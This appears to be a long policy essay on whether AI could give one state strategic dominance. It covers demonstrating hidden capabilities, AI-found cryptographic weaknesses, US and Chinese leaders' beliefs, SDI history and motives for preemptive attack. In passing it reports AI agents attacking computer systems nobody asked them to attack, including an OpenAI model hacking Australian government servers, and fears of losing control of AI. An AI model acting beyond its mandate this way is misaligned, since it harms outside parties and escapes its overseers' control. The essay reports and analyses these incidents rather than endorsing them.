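Letting the rival choose the target makes bluffing harder. A leader that chooses which radar to shut down may have spent years placing a spy there, while a bluffer asked to shut down a different one tomorrow would probably fail. But few governments would invite an enemy to attack their air defences, and breaking into a replica wouldn't prove that the leader could break into the real system.

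The rival also has to judge whether the test is as hard as it looks. If it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the leader has rigged the test so that anyone would pass, a 99 per cent credence in the leader's claim falls to about 64 per cent. Repeating the test doesn't help much if the same trick would work every time.

A state's silence can also be evidence. In the radar example, a bluffer stays silent 80 per cent of the time and a real leader only 20 per cent, so silence would cut the rival's credence that the lead is real from 10 per cent to under 3. But real leaders may nearly always hide what they have. If they gave demonstrations only 5 per cent of the time, while bluffers still gave them 20 per cent of the time, silence would raise the rival's credence slightly, to about 12 per cent. A demonstration would lower it to under 3, because a state that gave one would probably be bluffing.

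Even a perfect test shows only the capability it measures. A rival might be 90 per cent sure that the leader's AI is far better than its own, yet think such an AI would have only a one-in-ten chance of finding all the rival's submarines. It would then put the chance of a strategic monopoly at 9 per cent at most, since a monopoly would require both.

### Showing an advantage without losing it

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses "clandestine capabilities", which may stop working once the enemy learns about them, unlike a tank, which still works after the enemy has seen it. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept quiet about it. After a spy ring told Moscow, the United States lost much of this ability and took years to recover some of it.

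A government can't deter anyone with an ability it keeps secret. If it announces the ability without proof, the enemy may not believe it, but proof may help the enemy find a countermeasure. Before revealing an ability, Green and Long suggest weighing how easily the enemy could respond and whether the ability is unique, meaning that its owner couldn't replace it.

CANOPY WING was an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear weapons. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily if they had learned of them, so the United States had good reason to keep the programme secret. In 1983, however, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to prove that Moscow was lying. It could risk revealing this capability because the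 United States had other ways to listen in, and changing the codes and procedures would have been expensive for the slow Soviet bureaucracy.

A state can sometimes get around the problem by revealing what a weapon does and hiding how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests that a navy could prove it can hit ships from a certain distance while keeping the missile's technical details secret. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked but apparently fed them false information about the technology. By 1988 the CIA had seen no sign of a Soviet system to counter stealth.

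This is less useful for a cyberattack, because the rival can disconnect the affected network before it understands what happened. Other advantages from AI would survive better:

| Advantage | What a demonstration gives away | What the leader keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a rival's software | Which system to disconnect or repair | Little, once the rival has repaired it |
| A way to break an encryption method | Which method to abandon | Access to recorded messages, and to new ones until the rival switches |
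| A way to find submarines or launchers in existing data | That the rival's hiding methods have failed | Whatever still works after the rival changes them |
| A missile shield or a large drone force | Its size and some of its performance | Most of it, until the rival builds countermeasures |
| Fast economic growth | Almost nothing | Nearly all of it |
| An AI that keeps finding new flaws | One of its discoveries | The AI and its other discoveries |

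A leading state could prove subnuclear dominance more easily than a strategic monopoly. Its factories and drones would be just as useful after a demonstration, but if it showed a rival how vulnerable the rival's nuclear forces were, the rival could protect them better.

The leader has a way out, shown in the last row of the table. It could demonstrate one flaw in the rival's systems, giving up that flaw to suggest that it knows of many more, then do the same again after the rival had made repairs. The rival should believe the claim more each time, although it would never know whether the leader had any flaws left to demonstrate. If the rival had good AI too, it might find the remaining flaws first. The rival might also treat the second demonstration as an act of war.

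Secrecy can also leave the leader's own government in doubt. Holmes warns that a weapon may work badly if nobody has practised with it under realistic conditions. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, many players aren't allowed to know about the most secret weapons, which one American who works on such games called "magic pixie dust". The organisers ask these players to trust that the weapons exist.

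### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Cryptography offers unusually good tests. Only the owner of a secret key should be able to produce a digital signature, but anyone can check it. A laboratory that had broken a signature scheme could ask sceptics to write a message, then forge somebody else's signature on it. A bluffer could hardly do that without stealing that person's key. The laboratory would reveal nothing about its method, but everyone would know to stop using the scheme.

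Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company published in July. Its model found a serious weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a better attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. A cryptography blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explains that the HAWK attack is much easier to check because it runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES attack is a subtler speed-up. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but human experts often still have to check that the theorem states the intended claim.

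The companies revealed less about what they found next. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government but withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

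Outsiders have some reason to believe these findings, because two competing companies reported similar ones. Both also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. The move is expensive, so the promise is a costly signal, but a fairly weak one because the companies would eventually have had to move anyway to protect themselves against quantum computers. Officials in Beijing might also discount the similarity of the findings, since both companies had consulted the US government on what to disclose.

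Withholding the details made it hard even for experts to judge how serious the weaknesses were. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings. On Monday Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on encryption built for the quantum era, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. On Wednesday the National Security Agency, the American code-making and code-breaking agency, said older encryption should be replaced faster, starting immediately. It also joined two other government offices in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin fell sharply, and shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply.

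The United States had good reason to warn people, because its own banks and agencies use much of the same cryptography as everyone else. It also couldn't count on being the only country to find such weaknesses. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reported that Chinese models had helped researchers at universities in China and Finland find 63 flaws, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. This doesn't prove that Chinese models could have found the same mathematical weaknesses that the American models found.

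A rival can use the warning even if it doesn't include the methods. Chinese laboratories learn from it that a search for such weaknesses can succeed, and that they shouldn't expect to find these particular ones in the American post-quantum standards. The Chinese government learns that it should replace its older encryption, though that may take years. An executive order in June gave American agencies until 2035 to finish the switch (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

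New encryption also can't protect messages that an enemy has already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later, and the United States is presumably doing the same to them. An American ability to break older encryption would therefore keep some of its value for years after the disclosure.

### What outsiders can see

Rivals can judge a country's progress in AI without waiting for a demonstration. In *Racing Toward Clarity*, a chapter in her volume with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps suggests that governments could follow one another's progress through published test results, computing power and energy use.

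Benchmark scores are the easiest of these to compare, but they leave out secret models. Governments still pay attention to published abilities. Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, had named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

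A new mathematical proof is harder to fake than a high test score. If an AI company solves a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, a computer can check the proof line by line, and a company that was bluffing about its AI would have almost no chance of producing one. The proof is therefore strong evidence that the company has a very capable AI, but a rival would learn little from it about whether the AI could find submarines or keep a power grid shut down.

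Satellites can photograph data centres, and the cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much power they use. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, needs 1.5 kilowatts, a one-gigawatt site can run about 670,000 chips. Sales and customs records provide another estimate, although they miss smuggled chips. But a rival can't learn from either source what the chips are doing. If an intelligence explosion took place on a fixed stock of chips, the AI could become many times better without any change that a satellite could see.

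None of these indicators measures military effect, which also depends on the opponent. The same AI might find nearly every parked launcher but very few that keep moving among decoys. Benchmarks usually don't include an enemy that notices the attack and changes its defences.

Experts can also misjudge weapons they can see. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's point that Soviet warships looked invincible because their decks were crowded with missiles, guns and antennae. American ships looked less impressive because they stored their better missiles inside the hull.

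### Would better evidence make war less likely?

Kreps argues that ambiguity about AI is more dangerous than AI's capabilities. States that can't tell what a rival has tend to assume the worst, and may strike early because they fear falling behind. From 1945 to 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI could create a similar period because outsiders can't count its abilities the way they count missiles. Kreps would therefore prefer a fast and fairly open race to AGI over a slow and secretive one.

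Kreps thinks AGI could reduce misunderstandings by simulating how a blockade or sanctions might escalate. Governments and companies would build their own simulators but test them under shared rules, so nobody would have to hand over secrets or rely entirely on a rival's simulator.

The argument assumes that states stay open enough for others to follow test results and the scale of training. Kreps recognises that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up when its rival doesn't, and recommends small, verifiable steps. But a close race gives each side more reason to keep secrets. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, there would be far less time for small steps.

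Clear evidence could also provoke an attack. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume, warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes that a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. With weaker evidence, such a state might wait.

Whether evidence calms a rival depends on how likely the leader's advantage must seem before the rival attacks. Suppose the rival puts the chance that the leader has the advantage at 10 per cent, and one in ten leaders in this position does have it. Full disclosure would raise the rival's estimate to 100 per cent in one case out of ten and lower it to zero in the other nine. A patient rival that attacks only when its estimate is above 50 per cent would never attack without disclosure, but would attack in one case out of ten with it. A nervous rival that attacks at anything above 5 per cent would always attack without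 disclosure, but in only one case out of ten with it.

Kreps's advice therefore suits a nervous rival better than a patient one. A rival also has less to gain by attacking if it receives proof only after the leader has made itself safe from attack. As Karl Mueller stresses in the same volume, a rival acts on what it believes. So disclosure can prevent an attack over an imaginary lead only if the rival trusts the evidence.

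### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In the 1980s the Soviet Union had to decide how seriously to take an American claim about a technology that didn't exist yet. On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Its goal was a shield that could destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil, partly with lasers and other weapons in space. Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Soviet leadership on the defence industry, to reconstruct how Moscow responded.

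Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to weaken their ability to retaliate. Even an imperfect missile defence could do that after an American first strike, and American intelligence had reached a similar conclusion about Soviet defences.

A Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The Soviet Union had ended its own programme to destroy warheads with lasers in 1978, after disappointing results.

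A country that was far behind in AI might not be able to check a claim in this way. A Chinese laboratory a few months behind could compare American claims with the results of its own models. If it were several years behind, its scientists would have little relevant experience, so a lead might become harder for them to verify as it grew.

The United States also considered faking some of the evidence. In 1994 the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, reported that the Army had planned to deceive the Soviets during interceptor tests a decade earlier. If an interceptor came close but missed, the Army would set off explosives on the target to make it look like a hit. The first interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work, and officials dropped the plan before the successful test in June 1984. A Soviet analyst would still have been right to wonder whether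 that success was genuine.

The Soviet Union responded to SDI despite expert scepticism. Its defence industry saw SDI as a chance to get money for projects it already wanted. In July 1985 the government approved two large research programmes, one on ground-based missile defence and the other mainly on space weapons. They were supposed to give the country the technology for its own shield by 1995, in case it needed one. Podvig found that very few of the projects were new.

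One of them was Skif, a space-based laser for attacking satellites. The government wanted a launch quickly, so engineers prepared a mock-up without a working laser weapon. By the time they launched it in May 1987, Soviet leaders were more interested in limiting weapons in space and had cancelled most of the experiments planned for it. A software error kept the mock-up from reaching orbit.

In October 1986, just after the Reykjavik summit with Reagan, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American missile shield. Engineers proposed missiles that finished their climb sooner, missiles that rotated so that a laser couldn't keep heating one spot, better decoys, and weapons to destroy the shield's satellites. They also studied giving the large R-36M2 missile eight second stages, so that it would split into several targets early in its flight. Most of these ideas used proven technology and were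 fairly cheap.

The Soviet Union approved the countermeasure programmes in 1987 but never put the missile improvements into service, because it meant to use them only if arms control failed. Podvig argues that having the plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to stop insisting on limits to SDI and go ahead with arms reductions. He concludes that SDI had delayed those reductions, and he finds no evidence that it added substantially to the burden on the Soviet economy.

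Some Americans who worked on SDI give it more credit. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports that Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, always felt that the programme had played some role in ending the Cold War. Kataev's papers can't rule this out, since they are better evidence about Soviet weapons programmes than about what Soviet leaders privately feared. But they contradict the idea that the prospect of a shield would persuade Moscow to stop investing in missiles. In 1990 the Soviet Union twice tested a gliding warhead designed to evade American defences, and Russia tested it again in 2004 as part of its response to a newer American shield.

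## What do American and Chinese leaders appear to believe?

Podvig could reconstruct how Moscow viewed SDI because an adviser to the Soviet leadership had kept his papers. Outsiders have no comparable record for AI today, so they have to judge what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe from the leaders' public statements and actions.

Decisions that require a government to spend or give up a lot are the best evidence of what its leaders believe. If they were convinced that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate all the others, they should be willing to spend heavily on building it first and to keep the best chips away from rivals. Policy plans are weaker evidence because much of their wording is ceremonial, though officials do have to act on them. Former officials can speak more freely than serving ones, but they no longer see current intelligence. Speeches are the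 weakest evidence, because a president who wants to please voters or fend off regulation will talk about a race whether or not he believes in one.

Even a sincere statement can be hard to interpret. "Winning" at AI might mean selling more of it than anyone else, having stronger armed forces, or holding a strategic monopoly.

### The White House

President Donald Trump's best-known line on the subject could have any of the three meanings. At his golf resort in Ireland on 13 September 2026, a reporter asked him whether the AI industry should slow down. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). High stakes were a convenient argument for him because he was rejecting calls for a slowdown, and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the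 warnings.

His administration's documents are more specific. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government website, announces a race that "we intend to win" and says that whoever builds the largest ecosystem will set global standards and "reap the economic and security rewards". The wording closely follows the *AI Action Plan* of July 2025. The site's policies include exporting American chips, models and standards to allies. These documents describe market leadership with some military advantage.

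The word "superintelligence" also no longer reliably shows what American officials mean. On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an "era of Super Intelligence". Federal agencies must now use the new term in all official communications, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). The government adopted the term without a legal definition, and Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft one, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. On the website, the term covers lessons for schoolchildren. An analyst in Beijing who understood it in Bostrom's sense could mistake ordinary industrial policy for an attempt to dominate the world.

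People around Trump have disagreed about how much is at stake. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong, because none of the leading models was pulling away from the others. That amounts to rejecting the prospect of the large lead on which a monopoly depends. Vice-President JD Vance sounded more worried in a *New York Times* interview in May 2025. Asked about a pause in AI development, he wondered whether Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI if China didn't pause too. His fear is much closer to the belief that AI could give one state a monopoly on power, although he put it as a question.

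The administration's decisions on chips fit Sacks's view better. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the repeated loosening of chip restrictions suggests that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Supporters of the sales argued that they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and slow the growth of Chinese chipmakers. That reasoning makes sense in a long contest for customers, but the sales would be a strange risk if a few months of extra progress could decide who dominates the world.

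Federal spending suggests the same. According to CFR, the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. At its peak the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of American output, which would be around $120 billion a year today, or 36 times the federal figure. Trump's November 2025 order setting up the Genesis Mission compared the mission's urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but the mission's purpose is to speed up science using existing agencies and laboratories.

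The spending comparison leaves out defence and secret budgets. A government might also see no need to pay for an AI race that private companies are already funding. Low public spending is therefore weaker evidence of what leaders believe than the chip sales, which supplied the rival directly.

### Congress and the armed forces

A year after the USCC proposed its Manhattan-style programme, Congress took a much smaller step. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, it told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study AGI, including what rivals are doing about it. The choice of a committee suggests that legislators took the idea of a coming monopoly seriously enough to study it but probably weren't sure it was right.

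The sponsors of two more recent proposals seem more afraid that people will lose control of AI than that China will win with it. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, mentions a House bill that would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems and a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to halt AI development.

The armed forces mostly treat AI as a tool to use immediately. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for an "AI-first" force and put speed ahead of caution. Biddle, drawing on a CNN report, describes one result, a mistaken intelligence report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write in the spring of 2026. It indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Officers who rely on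 AI this readily must expect it to give them an advantage, but an ordinary military one.

The Pentagon has also fought with Anthropic, one of the country's leading AI companies, over surveillance and autonomous weapons. It then designated the company a supply-chain risk, even though Anthropic's Claude model was supporting American operations in Iran at the time, according to CFR. Officials who thought American power depended on the next few models would have had good reason to avoid hurting a company that might build them, but also good reason to bring it under control. The dispute therefore doesn't show whether officials believed this.

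OpenAI's interviews with national security leaders give the best view of how such leaders talk when they aren't campaigning. Pruet and colleagues thank 18 people by name, including former national security adviser H. R. McMaster and former under secretary of defense Colin Kahl. Most had left government, but several were running American nuclear weapons laboratories, and one was OpenAI's chief economist.

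None of the interviewees was confident that they could predict the future or that they knew the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Another interviewee thought officials had enough information about AI but lacked "visceral belief" in it.

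Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, came closest to describing a monopoly on power. Fitch thought it most important to reach advanced AI first, and imagined a country that goes quiet, uses its AI to put fusion power on the grid or design a $500 electric car, and can then "own the economy of the world". That country's dominance would be only subnuclear, because its rivals would still have their nuclear missiles.

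Pruet and colleagues treat a decisive advantage as an open technical question. A state could tolerate being slightly behind if AI improves gradually as computing power grows, but a small lead might be decisive if AI improves in sudden jumps. They also describe a "spiky" case in between, in which AI is extraordinary in a few areas, such as cyberattack, and unremarkable in others. They suspect that doubt about which case is right has produced a "false stability", in which governments put off expensive preparations because the experts disagree. If so, officials' present calm is weak evidence of what they would do after one convincing demonstration.

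OpenAI chose whom to interview and quote, and it benefits when officials take AI seriously. That makes the interviewees' uncertainty more believable, because a company promoting its product would have preferred bolder predictions.

### The AI companies

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has been more definite about what a Chinese lead would mean. He called for slower progress in AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

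He proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Superville and Tang report that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with him.

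Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much time as they lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Otherwise, he warns in a passage that Bauschard quotes, those projects would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". His example describes subnuclear dominance, but "dominate" could mean something stronger, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

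Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't stop while China continues, but finds the rest of Amodei's argument vague. Different countries might lead in different areas, with the best AI model for mathematics in America and the most widely used model in Chinese factories. Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control, then assuming that it will obey the Chinese government faithfully enough to conquer democracies for it. Amodei could answer that both outcomes are possible and that he wants to avoid both. He does say that Chinese projects could also lose control of their AI.

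Amodei's proposals also aren't fully consistent with a strong version of the monopoly belief. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, but the measured American lead is only months long. A slowdown that long would therefore need China's cooperation or some other American advantage. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, suggests that computing power is that advantage, since the United States has about nine times as much as China.

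Companies have a commercial interest in talking about a threat from China, because it helps them argue for lighter regulation, government contracts and tighter controls on foreign competitors. In August 2026, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that measures to speed up American innovation and slow down rivals were important. Amodei's call for limits on his own industry is harder to explain by commercial interest, but it is mainly evidence that he fears losing control of AI, and less about what he thinks China could do with it.

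Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Companies would have reason to sign such an accord whether or not they thought AI could give one state a monopoly on power.

### China's plans for the economy

Chinese policy documents focus on putting AI to use. The State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan in 2017 that called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for the penetration of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, in fields that include science, industry, consumption and public services. It sets no comparable target for reaching superintelligence.

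President Xi Jinping has described AI in similar terms. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he called for self-reliance in chips and software and for AI strongly oriented towards applications, and warned of unprecedented risks. That July he complained that the provinces were all proposing the same projects, in AI, computing power and electric cars, and asked whether they all needed to develop those industries. If Xi expected AI to decide the world order within a few years, he might still object to waste, but he would probably worry more about building too little.

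Chinese leaders talk about monopoly, usually in the commercial sense. Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. He spoke three days after the White House published its *AI Action Plan*, and the proposal made China look like a more generous partner than the United States.

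Translation adds to the uncertainty. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that can do many tasks. An American reader may take the term as a state commitment to build a humanlike mind when Chinese officials meant a better language model.

On this evidence, Beijing isn't racing for superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* supports that reading, noting that China's public statements and behavior don't obviously suggest it wants to reach superintelligence first, and that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

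Some people close to the Chinese state do want a race. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing and sits on China's main political advisory body, proposed in 2023 that the country treat AGI as a modern "two bombs, one satellite". That programme gave Mao's China nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. Zhu's proposal closely resembles the USCC's, and it also came from an adviser rather than the government.

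Chinese companies have been open about their ambitions too. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. William Hannas and colleagues at CSET argued in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) that China may be approaching AGI by another route, putting AI into factories and city services and letting it learn from the physical world. If they are right, a policy of AI adoption could also be a way to reach AGI.

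China also has money for a race. Bank of America analysts estimated that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach as much as 700 billion yuan ($98 billion) in 2025, more than half of it from government. The data centres and power stations this spending pays for would be useful both for ordinary AI adoption and for training a superintelligence.

Official silence does little to help decide between the two readings. Suppose an observer initially sees a 30 per cent chance that Beijing is secretly racing. A government that was racing might keep quiet 80 per cent of the time, and one that wasn't might keep quiet 95 per cent of the time because it had nothing to announce. Silence would then lower the observer's estimate only to about 27 per cent.

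China's treatment of foreign chips is more informative. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 and told the largest ones to stop buying another Nvidia chip. Suppose a racing government would do that 10 per cent of the time and any other government 40 per cent of the time. The observer's credence would then fall from 30 to about 10 per cent. These numbers are made up, and the real effect is probably smaller, because Nvidia had weakened both chips to satisfy American export rules and the regulators said they were worried about security. They may also have wanted to create customers for Chinese chipmakers, which would help China in a longer race.

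### What Chinese military researchers write

Chinese military writers have taken AI seriously since at least March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes how the match persuaded Chinese strategists that AI might one day help to command a war, because Go rewards planning and judgement over a whole board. Xiao (2025) found that military researchers read AlphaGo as a sign of American state power, although DeepMind was a London company owned by Google and no government had directed it to work on Go.

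That reading matters because companies produce most of America's AI. If Chinese officers assume that the US government backs each new model, they may treat a product launch as a military demonstration and a chief executive's essay as government policy. The assumption would be natural in China, where companies depend heavily on the party's goodwill.

China's official military statements describe a new kind of warfare. Its 2019 defence white paper stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and the Communist Party's 2022 congress called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. These are plans for better armed forces in an age when every major power has AI, not for one country to put itself beyond retaliation.

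The monopoly belief is more evident in Chinese writing about nuclear weapons, where it appears as a fear. Lora Saalman's *Fear of False Negatives* (2018) found that Chinese experts worried less about false alarms than about failing to detect a surprise attack, and that they saw American progress in autonomous systems as a threat to China's ability to retaliate. Better sensors and faster missiles would be enough to cause that fear, even in an officer who doesn't believe in superintelligence.

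Other Chinese specialists doubt that China's military can use AI well. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles by officers and defence academics, who complained about poor data, weak sensors and networks, and systems that commanders couldn't trust. Many thought China was behind the United States. Such articles are fairly good evidence of what specialists think, since they are mostly arguing with one another, but much weaker evidence of what Xi thinks, since he may never see them.

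### Is the race a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of China racing to superintelligence to gain lasting geopolitical dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He doesn't deny that the United States and China compete over AI.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds a commercial motive to the argument. Some people who tell this story probably believe it, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would gain from policies to beat China and that know more about AI than the officials they lobby. In earlier arms races, groups with inside knowledge and something to sell exaggerated foreign threats in the same way.

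The claim that China is racing America to build advanced AI could still come true. If Chinese leaders hear often enough that America is racing for world domination, they may decide that they have to compete. Americans would then cite the Chinese effort as proof that they had been right. Both governments would also become more secretive and less willing to work together on safety, making it harder for either to discover that it had misjudged the other.

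One reply is that American companies would profit from a perceived Chinese threat whether or not it was real, so the claim's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. NBC News reported in October 2025 that Chinese companies had also begun to talk about superintelligence. That makes it harder to treat the idea as an American invention, although what the companies say may not reflect what Chinese leaders believe.

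Aschenbrenner and other racers have a different answer. In *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that Beijing would mount an enormous AGI effort once it saw what the technology could do. If so, American talk affects only when that effort begins, and holding back would waste the American lead. This is plausible, because Chinese officials can see new models for themselves. But the timing matters if researchers could use the extra years to make AI safer. A Chinese government reacting to what AI can do might also build a different programme from one reacting to threats of domination.

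Ó hÉigeartaigh's claims about the present are better supported than those about the future. Chinese plans and chip policy look different from a crash programme. Showing that American rhetoric is changing Chinese leaders' minds would require evidence that they cite it when they make decisions, and those discussions are secret.

### The September 2026 summit

Xi visited the White House in late September, eleven days after Trump's remark in Ireland. Cory Alpert, in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), saw the visit as a chance to agree on guard rails for AI. On the second day of the visit, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Alpert argued that AI might now commit hostile acts that no politician had ordered.

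The visit led to steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. The two governments apparently agree that an AI accident could endanger both countries. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had already affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A hotline is weak evidence of whether leaders believe advanced AI could give one state a monopoly on power. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963 and went on building missiles for decades. Leaders who expected the winner of an AI race to rule the world would want a hotline too, because they would have even more reason to fear an accidental war. They would also want limits on how fast the other side could build AI, which a hotline doesn't provide.

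Trump signed the order renaming AI five days after the state dinner. In November, Amodei was still urging Washington to work with China on safety and keep US export controls.

### Other nuclear states

Russian President Vladimir Putin made the most extreme public statement of any nuclear-armed leader when he told students in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". In the same talk he said a monopoly would be undesirable, and promised that if Russia came first it would share its knowledge, as it shared its nuclear technology. Russia has since spent far less on AI than the United States or China. Putin may have meant what he said but lacked the means to act on it, or he may have been encouraging young people to study science.

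Britain and France seem more concerned about depending on others. In January 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to make Britain an "AI maker" instead of an "AI taker", and a month later President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. India has similar hopes. According to CFR, such middle powers are counting on widespread use of AI to matter as much as inventing it, which would make little sense if they expected the inventor to gain a monopoly.

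North Korea's Kim Jong Un called AI for military drones a top priority in 2025, which suggests he wants better weapons. There is little public evidence of what leaders in Pakistan or Israel think about a monopoly.

### How sure can anyone be?

Neither Washington nor Beijing acts as if it is confident that AI will give one state a monopoly on power. Washington has sold advanced chips to its main rival and spends modestly on AI research. Beijing has turned away some foreign chips and measures its progress by how widely AI is adopted. Belief in a coming monopoly is therefore probably not settled policy in either capital. We can be somewhat more confident of this for Washington, where more officials speak in public and more documents leak.

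It is much harder to say how likely individual leaders think a monopoly is, because a president who put the chance at 2 per cent might make the same speeches and sign the same budgets as one who put it at 15 per cent. Vance's remark and the fears of Chinese nuclear experts suggest that some people in both countries consider a monopoly a real possibility.

Much of the best evidence is also old by the standards of AI. The AI Plus targets, China's restrictions on Nvidia and Trump's decision on the H200 all date from 2025. Amodei dates the sharp acceleration in AI to the summer of 2026, and the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts only in November. Leaders in either capital could have changed their minds since then without yet making a decision that outsiders can see.

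## When would a rival attack rather than wait?

A government that believed its rival was about to gain a strategic monopoly could attack the rival's AI programme while it still had the chance. Karl Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues' volume lists many ways to attack, including missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination. The targets could be data centres, chip factories, power stations, the models themselves or the people who build them. Some of these attacks could start a nuclear war, so the government would have to weigh that risk against the risk of doing nothing.

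### A promise nobody can enforce

Attacking can be rational for a rival because the leader can't credibly promise to keep to a settlement once it is much stronger. Fearon described this commitment problem in 1995. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell showed how large and fast the shift in power has to be to cause a war.

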